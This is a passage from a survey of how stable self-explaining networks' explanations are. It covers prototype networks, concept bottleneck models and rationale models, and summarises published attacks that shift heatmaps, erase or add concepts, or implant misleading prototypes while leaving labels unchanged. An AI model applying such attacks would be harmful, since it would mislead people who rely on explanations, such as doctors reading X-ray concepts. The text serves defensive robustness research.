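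The attack mostly made the distances in the explanation more similar. The 15 distances ranged from 0.23 to 2.34 before the attack and from 0.94 to 1.63 after it, and the 1 ended up almost as close as the 0. Over the whole test set, the distances to the correct digit's prototypes and to the closest wrong digit's prototypes had almost the same distribution after the attack. Some information about the digit must have survived, because otherwise the closest of nine wrong digits would usually have been closer than the one correct digit.

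### Why the nearest prototype does not decide the label

PrototypeDL scores each digit by adding up the distances to all 15 prototypes, each multiplied by a weight, so the nearest prototype does not by itself determine the prediction. A large distance to a prototype of a wrong digit can raise the score of the right one. For example, a network with three prototypes, one 2 and two 0s, might compute the score for "2" as −2 times the distance to the 2, plus the distances to both 0s. The score for "0" would use the same weights with opposite signs.

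| Image | Distance to the 2 | Distance to the first 0 | Distance to the second 0 | Score for "2" | Score for "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attacked | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

After the attack, the first 0 is the nearest prototype, but the label is still 2. The second 0 is far away, and that distance helps keep the score for "2" above the score for "0". The smallest distance alone therefore doesn't explain the label correctly, because the label depends on all three distances and their weights.

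A network that predicted the label of the nearest prototype would not have this problem, because moving an image closer to a prototype of a 0 than to any prototype of a 2 would also change the label. An attacker could still switch the explanation from one prototype of a 2 to another.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) leaves the network unchanged but builds explanations that guarantee the prediction, meaning that every input matching the explanation receives the same label. "The nearest prototype is a 0" could not be such an explanation for the attacked 2, because the network labels most images near a 0 as 0. A sufficient explanation would have to include more of the distances to prototypes. The guarantee covers only the label, so a small change to the image may still change the explanation.

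### How ProtoPNet compares parts of images

PrototypeDL compares whole images, which works for centred digits but not for photographs of birds in different poses. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, compares parts of images instead. One prototype might represent the head of a particular species, and the explanation would show the head in the new photograph beside a head from a training photograph.

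A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. Each prototype p is a vector of the same length, and its similarity to a grid vector z is

s(z, p) = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + η))

The small constant η keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. If η is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2.

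Computing this score at every position produces a small map for each prototype. ProtoPNet enlarges the map to the size of the photograph to make a heatmap and draws a box around the pixels with the highest values. The final layer receives only the highest score on each map. For each prototype, the layer's weights start at 1 for the prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, and later training adjusts them.

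During training, ProtoPNet also replaces each prototype with the closest grid vector from a training image of the same class, so it can show a piece of a real photograph for every prototype.

A typical ProtoPNet for the CUB birds has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species, and an explanation shows only the few with the highest scores. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) found that an average of 1,348 prototypes per photograph scored more than a tenth of the highest score. Most of these have no effect on a given class's score, because 99.3% of the final layer's weights were practically zero. About 14 prototypes per class remain, so showing the top five still omits most of that score. *Tell me why* (2025) proposes stating what fraction of the total prediction the displayed prototypes account for.

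### Matching a bird's head to its stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They designed two experiments, each to break one half of this condition.

In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head. They then used 40 steps of PGD to search for a change that made the prototype more similar to the stomach and less similar to the head. They altered only the patches concerned, by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. In their examples, people could not see the change and the label stayed correct, but the network matched the head prototype to the stomach with a very high score.

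ProtoPNet's design makes it easy for an attack to move the region a heatmap highlights without changing the predicted label. The final layer receives the highest score on each prototype's similarity map but not the position of that score, which the heatmap shows. If the head prototype scores 4.0 on the head and 0.5 on the stomach, an attack that swaps the two scores moves the heatmap's peak to the stomach and leaves every class score unchanged.

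Hoffmann and colleagues then measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 200 correctly classified test photographs and tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes to a different patch. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the five prototypes scored higher on the new patch than on the old one. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs for a ProtoPNet built on the network ResNet-18 and on 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

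An attack counted as successful if it moved a match to any other patch, including one next to the original, and the attacker had five prototypes to try. The success rates therefore show that an attacker can almost always move some match, but not that nearly every bird's head can be matched to its stomach. The example photographs show that such absurd matches are possible.

An ordinary attack on the predicted labels with the same budget reduced both networks' accuracy to zero, so the explanations were about as fragile as the predictions. Adversarial training made the misplaced matches much rarer but greatly reduced accuracy.

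Hoffmann and colleagues point out that anyone can see that a stomach is a bad match for a head. They worry more about medical images, where a reader may be using the explanation to learn what a disease looks like and so could not recognise such an error.

### Compression artefacts as hidden evidence

Their second experiment needed no attacker. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files, which leaves artefacts that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident if a data set combined images from two sources.

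Hoffmann and colleagues then gave the trained networks test photographs of the compressed species, with and without compression. Removing the compression sharply lowered the best-matching prototype's score, although the two versions looked alike. The scores did not all fall by the same proportion, and in the photographs the researchers examined in detail, the two versions had different best-matching prototypes.

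| Network under ProtoPNet | Accuracy with the same compression as in training | Accuracy with no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The whole loss of accuracy comes from half the species, because the other half's test photographs were never compressed and are identical in both columns. Since the species have similar numbers of test photographs, accuracy on the species with compressed photographs must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points, which is more than the overall drop.

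The networks had evidently learnt to use the artefacts to identify the species. With compression, their accuracy was two to five points higher than that of ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs. The explanations did not reveal this. They displayed a patch of the bird and a similar-looking patch from a training photograph, so a reader would assume that the two matched because of the plumage.

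The label often changed too, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the first that explanations are unstable, but stronger evidence that a reader can misunderstand a stable one. When all the photographs of a species are compressed, the matches look sensible, which hides the problem. Compressing random training images from every species largely removed the effect.

### Checking matches against body parts

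Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed two scores for comparing designs, both based on the body parts marked in the CUB photographs. For each prototype, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point most similar to it and listed the marked parts inside the box.

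The stability score is the percentage of cases in which adding noise to the photograph leaves this list unchanged. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent across different photographs of the same species. A prototype counts as consistent if at least one part, such as the beak, falls inside its box in at least 80% of those photographs.

Huang and colleagues tested five existing designs and their own, each built on five different image networks. The table gives the lowest and highest results for random noise:

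| Design | Stability | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 19.8–28.9 | 10.0–21.5 | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8–60.4 | 15.1–31.6 | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 55.3–62.7 | 32.4–48.5 | 78.4–82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 53.5–64.7 | 39.9–61.4 | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 58.2–67.5 | 46.8–63.1 | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 63.5–72.1 | 56.5–72.0 | 82.5–86.5% |

Under random noise, ProtoPNet's matches shifted to a different body part in at least 40% of cases. Even in the best result in the table, the body part changed in more than a quarter of cases. Huang and colleagues also used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for harmful noise, and report that the results agreed with those for random noise.

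The low consistency scores are a separate problem. Even across unaltered photographs of a single species, most of ProtoPNet's prototypes did not consistently match one body part, so a reader who took a prototype to mean "wing" would often be wrong.

The stability score counts a match as unstable if the box shifts by a few pixels and loses the mark for the throat, even if it still contains the beak and the forehead. A match counts as stable even when the box lies on empty background both before and after noise is added, because the box contains no parts either time. The score also doesn't measure how much the similarity changes. *Tell me why* applies both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with precisely labelled parts, which should reduce the errors that come from CUB's single-point marks.

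More accurate designs tended to be more stable when they used the same image network. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. This pattern does not always hold across different image networks. ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy and a stability of 57.6 with ResNet-34. With a ResNet-50 first trained on a large collection of wildlife photographs, its accuracy rose to 85.5% but its stability fell to 45.8.

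Building the prototypes into the network may not make explanations more stable either. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) extracts prototypes from image classifiers after ordinary training. On four image networks, its stability scores were 11 to 23.7 points higher than those of earlier prototype networks. SENN's designers had hoped that built-in explanations would be more stable than those added afterwards.

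### Changing only what lies outside the box

Each vector in the grid depends on pixels well outside its own region, because every convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. A box around a bird's head can therefore mislead a reader into assuming that the network looked only at the head. The grid is also coarse. In Schlinge and colleagues' networks, it has 7 by 7 positions, so 49 numbers cover the whole photograph.

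Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested how much a prototype's score depends on pixels outside its box. They took the best-matching prototype in each CUB test photograph and used PGD to lower its score, changing only pixels outside the box. If the match depended only on what was inside the box, these changes would not lower the score.

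They recorded how far the score fell, how much the box moved (0% means that it stayed in place and 100% that the old and new boxes did not overlap), and how many more prototypes of other species now scored higher. All four designs used ResNet-34:

| Design | Fall in score | Movement of the box | Prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
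| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |

The score of ProtoPNet's best match fell by almost a quarter even though nothing inside the box had changed. With VGG-16, an older image network in which each grid position depends on a smaller area of the image, the score fell by only 7.0%. This supports the view that the problem occurs because each position depends on a large area.

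The search allowed a total change of 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 times the limit used by Hoffmann and colleagues, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of changes too faint to see. This matters less here than in an ordinary attack, because the search tests the claim that pixels outside the box are irrelevant to the match. If they are, even visible changes to them should not affect it.

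TesNet did best on three of the four measures. To find out why, Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from its training loss, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the reason is TesNet's similarity function, which projects the grid vector onto the prototype instead of using the logarithm of a distance. ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula is very steep near a perfect match. If the squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.02, the score falls from 4.6 to 3.9, a loss of 15%. Part of TesNet's advantage in the first column may therefore come from the formula itself. But TesNet also had the fewest prototypes overtake its best match, and that count depends less on the formula.

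### Newer designs

Several newer networks make the prototypes compete. PIP-Net treats each channel of the feature grid as a prototype and has no separate prototype vectors. A softmax at every position makes the channels' values add up to 1, so that ideally each patch matches only one prototype. PIP-Net also trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image, with an objective that favors assigning the same prototype to a patch in both copies.

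Schlinge and colleagues compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four data sets. They slightly changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and added mild noise, blur and JPEG compression, all at once. They did not search for worst-case changes. PIP-Net's matches were the most stable in both position and strength. The researchers had expected this because PIP-Net is trained on similar changes. Networks with more stable prototype rankings did not always have more stable class predictions.

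*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) also uses a softmax to make the prototypes compete for each position, but it fixes the prototypes in advance, at right angles to one another, and trains the rest of the network to fit them. It trains in one stage with only the ordinary classification loss, whereas PIP-Net needs two stages and two extra loss terms. A small change to the image can still alter the features that OPAL compares with the prototypes, so fixing the prototypes does not guarantee stable matches.

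Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) are less positive about PIP-Net than Schlinge and colleagues are. In a photograph shown in *ProtoQuant*, changing one region, even an irrelevant one, gives PIP-Net very different top prototypes. This is a single example, but the change is local, whereas every change in the comparison that PIP-Net won affected the whole image.

Their own network, ProtoQuant, leaves an already trained image network untouched and learns a fixed list of typical feature vectors to serve as prototypes. They ran Sacha and colleagues' benchmark on two versions of it and on two other recent designs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, while the other three rows use vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches:

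| Design | Fall in score | Movement of the box | Prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant (ConvNeXt) | 6.80% | 11.72% | 0.34 | 87.92%, 86.19% |
| ProtoQuant (transformer) | 0.07% | 20.30% | 0.23 | 85.21%, 84.86% |
| ProtoViT | 2.92% | 21.68% | 1.28 | 85.40%, 82.80% |
| InfoDisent | 0.11% | 0.37% | 13.66 | 83.66%, 67.21% |

ProtoQuant kept its accuracy and its ranking of prototypes far better than the designs of 2019 to 2022 did. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from ProtoQuant's list of vectors, because the older designs ran on ResNet-34, a weaker image network. The best match's score fell about a hundred times as much in the ConvNeXt version as in the transformer version, so the image network clearly matters a great deal. The box still moved by about 20% in the transformer version. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate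 methods of drawing the heatmap, but that doesn't help a reader who has only the heatmap.

InfoDisent would have ranked among the most stable networks tested if only the fall in score had been measured. Its best match barely weakened or moved, but almost 14 prototypes of other species overtook it and accuracy fell by more than 16 points. If many prototypes have nearly equal scores, a tiny change is enough to reorder them. Schlinge and colleagues saw something similar in PIP-Net, whose softmax limits every score to between 0 and 1 and leaves the top five close together.

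A softmax may also make the attack less effective. ProtoQuant uses a sharp softmax, which pushes the winning score towards 1. When the score is close to 1, small changes to the pixels hardly affect it, so a gradient-based search has little to guide it. Some of the smallest figures in the table may be small because the search was weak, and an attack designed for these networks could do better.

### Birds that look like cars

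All these tests alter the photograph, whereas Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the model's stored prototypes. Their version of ProtoViT classified bird species with 85% accuracy while explaining each prediction by comparison with pieces of cars. Because the input stays the same, this is not an explanation attack and does not measure stability. It shows that high accuracy is no evidence that the network compares images using the features a person sees in a prototype's picture.

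## Networks that predict named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models use concepts that people have named and labeled in the training data, so readers don't have to guess what the concepts mean, as they must with SENN's concepts or a network's prototypes. A small change to the image can still alter the predicted concepts without altering the predicted label. In the most detailed test so far, Sinha and colleagues erased about two thirds of the concepts they targeted.

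### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary network. They give one of its layers exactly one unit per concept, and add a training loss that pushes each unit towards the label people gave that concept. The converted network computes

f(x) = g(h(x))

The encoder h turns the image into concept values, and the label predictor g computes a label from those values alone. Only the training images need concept labels.

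Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists also use to assess severity, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify the species in the CUB bird photographs, using 112 of the 312 attributes.

The bird labels contained many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues set the labels for each species by majority vote. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, point out that a photograph may therefore carry labels for a tail or belly that it does not show. A network can get such labels right by recognising the species, without looking at the tail. Knowing the grade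 of a knee X-ray is not enough to predict its labels in this way, because knees with the same grade can have different readings, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe a study in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of an image that showed a concept and found that bottleneck models still predicted it.

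For the birds, g is a single linear layer, so the relevance scores are fixed, as in most prototype networks. For the X-rays, g is a small three-layer network, so the effect of one reading depends on the others, and the explanation consists of the readings alone.

The labels do make the concepts more meaningful. Koh and colleagues also trained a SENN on the X-rays and tried to recover the ten readings from it with a linear formula. The typical error was about 0.53 for the bottleneck models but 0.68 for SENN, the same as for an ordinary network. The concepts SENN learned were therefore not the ones radiologists use.

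Named concepts also let a user correct the network. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is only an artefact can change that prediction, and the network then recomputes the grade.

### Sequential and joint training

In sequential training, the encoder first learns to predict the concepts, and then g learns to predict the label from the encoder's output. The label never influences the concepts. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

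L_y + λL_c

where L_y is the error in the label, L_c is the total error in the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With a very small λ, the result is close to an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tested independent training, in which g learns from the true concept labels instead of the predicted ones.

| Training | Wrong species (birds) | Wrong concepts (birds) | Grade error (X-rays) | Concept error (X-rays) |
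|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

Joint training recovers most of the accuracy that the bottleneck loses on birds, but it may do so partly through leakage. Sinha and Zhang use this term for concept values that carry information beyond the concept. Two species might both have black wings, for example, but the network could learn to output 0.8 for one and 0.9 for the other. A reader sees "black wings" both times, while g uses the difference to tell the species apart. Sinha and Zhang cite Mahinpei and colleagues, who found significant leakage under joint training.

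### Erasing and adding concepts

Sinha and colleagues used an explanation attack on the concept values. They searched for the image change δ within the budget that moves h(x + δ) furthest from h(x) while keeping every pixel valid and the label unchanged. In practice, they combined a term for the concepts with a term for the label and changed every pixel by a tiny amount at each step. The search stopped when the label changed or the budget ran out. For the X-rays, where the predicted grade is a continuous number, the label term penalised drift from the original grade.

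The attack has three versions. Erasure removes one chosen concept at a time, introduction adds concepts that were absent, and confounding does both at once. A concept counts as present if its predicted probability is at least 0.5.

Besides the birds and X-rays, they used a version of MNIST with 12 concepts. Ten of these state which digit the image shows, and the other two record whether the printed digit has straight or curved lines. They drew 500 test images from each data set and skipped those with a wrong label or poor concept predictions. The last column of the table shows what happened to the jointly trained networks under an ordinary attack on the label:

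| Attack and measure | Data | Joint | Sequential | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: targeted concepts removed | MNIST | 67% | 44% | 4% |
| | Birds | 66% | 56% | 1% |
| | X-rays | 62% | 54% | 0% |
| Introduction: new concepts, relative to the original number | MNIST | 114% | 71% | 53% |
| | Birds | 33% | 30% | 8% |
| Combined: overlap of concepts before and after | MNIST | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
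| | Birds | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Combined: average change in a reading | X-rays | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts present both before and after the attack divided by the number present at either time. It is 1 if nothing changed and 0 if none of the original concepts remain. On the birds, the combined attack mostly removed concepts. The jointly trained network kept 31% of its original concepts and gained new ones equal to 13% of the original number. Those averages imply an overlap of about 0.27 rather than the reported 0.20, but with either figure, most of the original explanation was lost.

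The MNIST results are the least worrying in practice, even though the attack more than doubled the number of concepts. Each digit has only two or three concepts before the attack, and one of them names the digit. If the network labels an image 7 but leaves out the concept for 7, the reader knows something is wrong, which they wouldn't know from a missing "black wings" concept.

The ordinary attack's low erasure rates understate its effect on the concepts. Those rates come from a search of 1,000 steps. In the combined search, which had 5,000 steps, the ordinary attack reduced the overlap on the birds to 0.51. Attackers who aim only to change the label can therefore disturb the explanation too, though less than those who target it directly.

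It is less certain how visible the changes were, because Sinha and colleagues give budgets of 30 for MNIST, 10 for the X-rays and 0.2 for the birds without stating the pixel scale. The first two make sense only on a scale from 0 to 255, where they allow changes of about 12% and 4% of the range. If the birds' budget is on the same scale, it is less than a thousandth of the range, and the birds' concepts would be extremely fragile. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be a fifth of the range, and the changes would be easy to see.

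The details of the search make the smaller interpretation of the budgets more likely. With images scaled from 0 to 1, 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, so budgets of 0.2 and 0.4 on that scale would have given the same result. But doubling the budget for the bird images raised the erasure rate from 65% to 99%.

The label can stay the same despite these changes, for the same reasons as in SENN. At almost any point, the X-ray network's ten readings can change in nine independent directions without changing its single grade. The bird network has fewer concepts than species, so the attack has to rely on the margin by which the predicted species outscores the others.

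### Whether sequential training is safer

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack. They expected this because concepts trained partly on the label are more likely to pick up accidental correlations with it. Their erasure results support the conclusion on all three data sets, but the gap is large only on MNIST. On the bird data set, the rates over three training runs were 66 ± 7% and 56 ± 4%, and the two kinds of training differed very little under the other two attacks.

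The combined attack on the X-rays gave the opposite result. It moved the sequentially trained network's readings by 1.06 on average, nearly twice as much as the jointly trained network's. The reading that moved least changed by 0.35 in the sequentially trained network and 0.13 in the jointly trained one. Sinha and colleagues do not comment on this reversal. It matters because they class only the X-ray data set as high risk and recommend sequential training for medical uses, where accurate concepts are most important.

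Some of the extra fragility on the birds may also come from weak training on the concepts rather than from training the two parts together. Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001 in joint training, while Koh and colleagues used 0.01. Sinha and colleagues' jointly trained network got 13% of the concepts wrong and their sequentially trained one 7%, whereas Koh and colleagues' networks both got about 3% wrong.

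The results support sequential training mainly as a defence against the erasure of single concepts. Attempts to erase a single concept still succeeded about half the time in sequentially trained networks.

### What a false bone spur would mean

On the X-rays, Sinha and colleagues counted an erasure as successful only if the reading moved by more than 2, a change they believe could significantly shift a diagnosis. This threshold is more than three times the network's typical error of just under 0.6. The combined attack has to move all ten readings at once, and it moved each of them less. On the jointly trained network, it changed the readings by an average of 0.57, which is no larger than the network's typical error.

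In one example from Sinha and colleagues, the attack raised the reading for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone to a very high value without changing the severity grade. They warn that a doctor might respond with expensive drugs or even surgery for a problem that does not exist.

A careful doctor could notice a wrong spur value by looking at the X-ray, where spurs should be visible, or by seeing that a severe spur fits poorly with a low grade, since doctors use spurs to assess the grade. But the network is meant to save doctors from checking every reading, and a moderately high value might fit the grade well enough to go unnoticed.

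Correcting the false spur reading can even make the grade less accurate. Suppose a simple network computes severity as half the sum of two readings, one for spurs and one for narrowing of the joint. The true readings are 1 and 3, so the grade is 2. An attack changes them to 3 and 1, and the grade is still 2. The doctor sees that the spur reading is wrong and resets it to 1. The network now computes a grade of 1, which is too low, because the narrowing reading is still wrong and the false spur reading no longer offsets it. Correcting readings works well when the network makes isolated mistakes, but an attack that preserves the label produces mistakes that offset each other.

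### Fixed concepts and a different label

Opsahl and Antun attacked bottleneck models by looking for small image changes that altered the predicted label but left every concept prediction the same. Their search is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the label. When a concept is about to switch between present and absent, the search cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible.

They tested it on CUB and on ConceptShapes, a set of artificial images they designed. Each image shows two shapes, such as a triangle and a rectangle, and the concepts describe features such as colours and outlines.

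| Data | Success of their attack | Success of ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes and 9 concepts | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The label can change while the predicted concepts stay the same, even though the label depends only on the concepts. This can happen because a concept prediction here means present or absent, while the label predictor receives exact values. Suppose the network predicts species A when the first concept has the larger value, and species B when the second does. Values of 0.9 and 0.6 give A, and values of 0.6 and 0.9 give B. Both concepts count as present each time, so a reader who sees only a list of concepts gets the same explanation for two different labels.

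The exact concept values changed under the attack, so the full explanation did respond to it. The rounded version leaves out information that decides the label. Displaying the exact values would reveal the change, although few people could explain why a value of 0.6 for "striped wing" should make the bird another species. A network that rounded its concepts before predicting the label would not have this problem, since the same list of concepts would always give the same label.

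The result for CUB needs some caution. About half of the test images had 15 or more wrong concepts out of 112, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as random guessing. Sinha and colleagues' jointly trained network did no better, with an error rate of 13%, or about 15 mistakes per image. Koh and colleagues' networks made three or four mistakes per image, and neither attack on CUB shows how fragile concepts learnt that well are. The attack succeeded less often on ConceptShapes, where the networks did learn the concepts properly.

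### Robust labels do not mean robust explanations

Studies disagree about whether concept bottlenecks make networks more or less robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* attributes much of this disagreement to researchers measuring different things. For example, Rasheed and colleagues found in 2024 that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, kept more of their accuracy under weak and moderate attacks than ordinary networks did. That finding is about labels, so it is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' result, in which the label never changed.

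Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied a model that predicts the emotions in film music. It first estimates seven features, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then computes eight emotion ratings from them with a linear layer. An attack on the ratings did much less damage to this model than to ordinary networks. One of the ordinary networks had the same layers but was not trained on the seven features, so the benefit seems to come from learning the features and not from the narrow layer that holds them. The model was somewhat less accurate on unaltered music. Hoedt and colleagues measured the attack's effect only on the emotion ratings, so their results don't show whether the seven features stayed stable.

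*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) separates the two kinds of robustness most clearly. Each image shows five handwritten digits side by side, and the network recognises each digit as a concept before predicting their sum. The images include only combinations of digits that differ in all five places whenever their sums differ, so a network can misread two digits and still identify the correct combination.

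Chen and Zhao compared two methods of computing the sum from the digits, using the same trained digit recogniser for both. When they attacked one digit with a budget of 0.11, the accuracy of the standard method fell below 40%, while the method that tolerates misread digits stayed above 80%. Both explanations would have shown the same misread digit. The second method protects the label by ignoring errors in the concepts, so an attack can alter the explanation more without changing the label. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, proposes a defence called SPECTRA, whose main measure is also how far the concepts must move before the label changes.

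Chen and Zhao also found that attacking any one concept sharply reduced accuracy on the rest. In their traffic-sign data, diamond-shaped signs are always white, and the network had apparently learnt to use each feature as evidence for the other. An attacker who wants to falsify only one concept may therefore falsify others too.

Sinha and Zhang's survey compares ten concept bottleneck designs and lists only two as robust to small changes. It uses one column for both changes to the input and changes to the concepts, and it does not separate the stability of the concepts from that of the labels.

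### Concepts from language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so several newer designs have a language model propose or label the concepts. This has made bottleneck models possible for data sets as large as ImageNet. Baniecki and Biecek, who manipulated a bird classifier so that its explanations used pieces of cars, argue that ordinary bottleneck models resist this attack because human labels fix what each concept means. But they suspect that models with generated concepts and labels could be open to more sophisticated attacks.

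*Interpretable but Fragile?*, from September 2026, includes a small test of generated concepts. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a bottleneck model built on the same trained network. The test images come from a generator with its own layer of named concepts, so the researchers can alter an image either by slightly changing the random numbers the generator starts from or by switching some concepts and having the generator redraw the image.

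On bird images, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ResNet at every strength of random change. Only the difference with five concepts switched remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers searched for harmful changes, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ResNet to changes in the random numbers but less robust to changes in the generator's concepts.

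They then took a ten-class data set with 18 human-named concepts and had a language model supply up to 18 more. With 27 concepts, the largest redrawing changed 9.29% of the bottleneck model's labels and 9.42% of the ResNet's. With 36 concepts, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. The differences between the two models are too small to suggest that generated concepts make labels more stable or more fragile.

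When the generator redraws a bird with different wings, the bird itself has changed and a good explanation should change too, so these experiments do not test an attack on explanations. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to real photographs or to jointly trained models, and do not replace tests that alter pixels. Sinha and colleagues attacked concepts while leaving the label unchanged, but these experiments include no equivalent attack on generated concepts.

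Evidence from language models suggests such a test would be worthwhile. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines a method that translates a language model's internal activity into a short list of active concepts. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the lists by roughly 30%. After stronger, deliberate attacks, a simple classifier could still identify the text's general subject from the model's internal activity about as well as before, so the lists had changed more than the activity had. These lists are post-hoc explanations, since the model does not compute its output from them. In a bottleneck model, the same instability would affect the values the network uses to make its predictions.

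## Networks that select the words or graph edges they use

Rationale models explain a prediction by showing which parts of the input they used. A selector network reads a text and marks each word 1 or 0, and a predictor network then classifies the text from the words marked 1. The words correspond to SENN's concepts, and the marks to its relevance scores. Some graph networks similarly select edges, such as the bonds in a molecule. The meaning of a word or a bond is clear, but a small change in the input can still change the selection greatly.

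### How a rationale model works

Lei and colleagues proposed the design in 2016, according to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). The selector R gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale and uses these probabilities to draw a mask m of 0s and 1s. The predictor C then computes the label ŷ:

m = R(x)

ŷ = C(m ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means that the network multiplies the list of numbers representing each word by that word's mark, which turns unselected words into zeros. Some versions select whole sentences instead of words.

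The training texts usually have labels but no marks showing which words to select, so both networks learn from the labels alone. A penalty stops the selector from selecting every word. One common penalty grows with the gap between the share of words selected and a target share. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a further term that favours coherent phrases over scattered words.

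The predictor receives only the selected words, which is the design's main attraction. An unselected word can still affect the label by influencing what the selector picks, because the selector reads the whole text. In an extreme case, the selector could select only a comma in every positive review and only a full stop in every negative one. The predictor would then classify every review correctly from punctuation. The explanation would show exactly what the predictor received, but not why the review was positive.

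### Measuring a change in a selection

The local Lipschitz estimate does not work well for text. It divides by the size of the input change, but the smallest edit to a text is usually a whole word. The distance between "good" and "great" also depends on the numbers a network uses to represent them.

Inserting words causes another problem, because the masks before and after have different lengths. Suppose a four-word text has the mask 0, 1, 0, 1 and someone adds a word at the front. If the network still selects the same two words, the new mask is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Three of the first four entries differ when the masks are compared position by position.

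*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures that avoid these problems. One is the overlap between the network's selection and the words that people marked as the reason for the label. The other is the share of inserted words that the network selects, which should be zero if those words are irrelevant.

For example, suppose people mark four words in a review and the network selects five, including three of those four. The F1 score, which measures the overlap, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total of the two counts, or 6/9 = 0.67. After someone inserts five meaningless words, the network selects two of the marked words and three (60%) of the inserted ones. The F1 score falls to 4/9 = 0.44.

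The overlap score can miss a change because it stays the same when the network swaps one marked word for another. It therefore helps to count how many of the originally selected words the network still selects.

### Inserted words that change the explanation

Chen and colleagues tested whether rationale models resist attacks meant to change the predicted label, since a selector can leave out misleading text. They added sentences such as "The tea looks horrible" to beer reviews. Under their strongest attack, rationale models in many cases lost less than 10% of their performance, while models that read the whole text lost 11% to 27%. The benefit depended heavily on the added sentence's position and wording.

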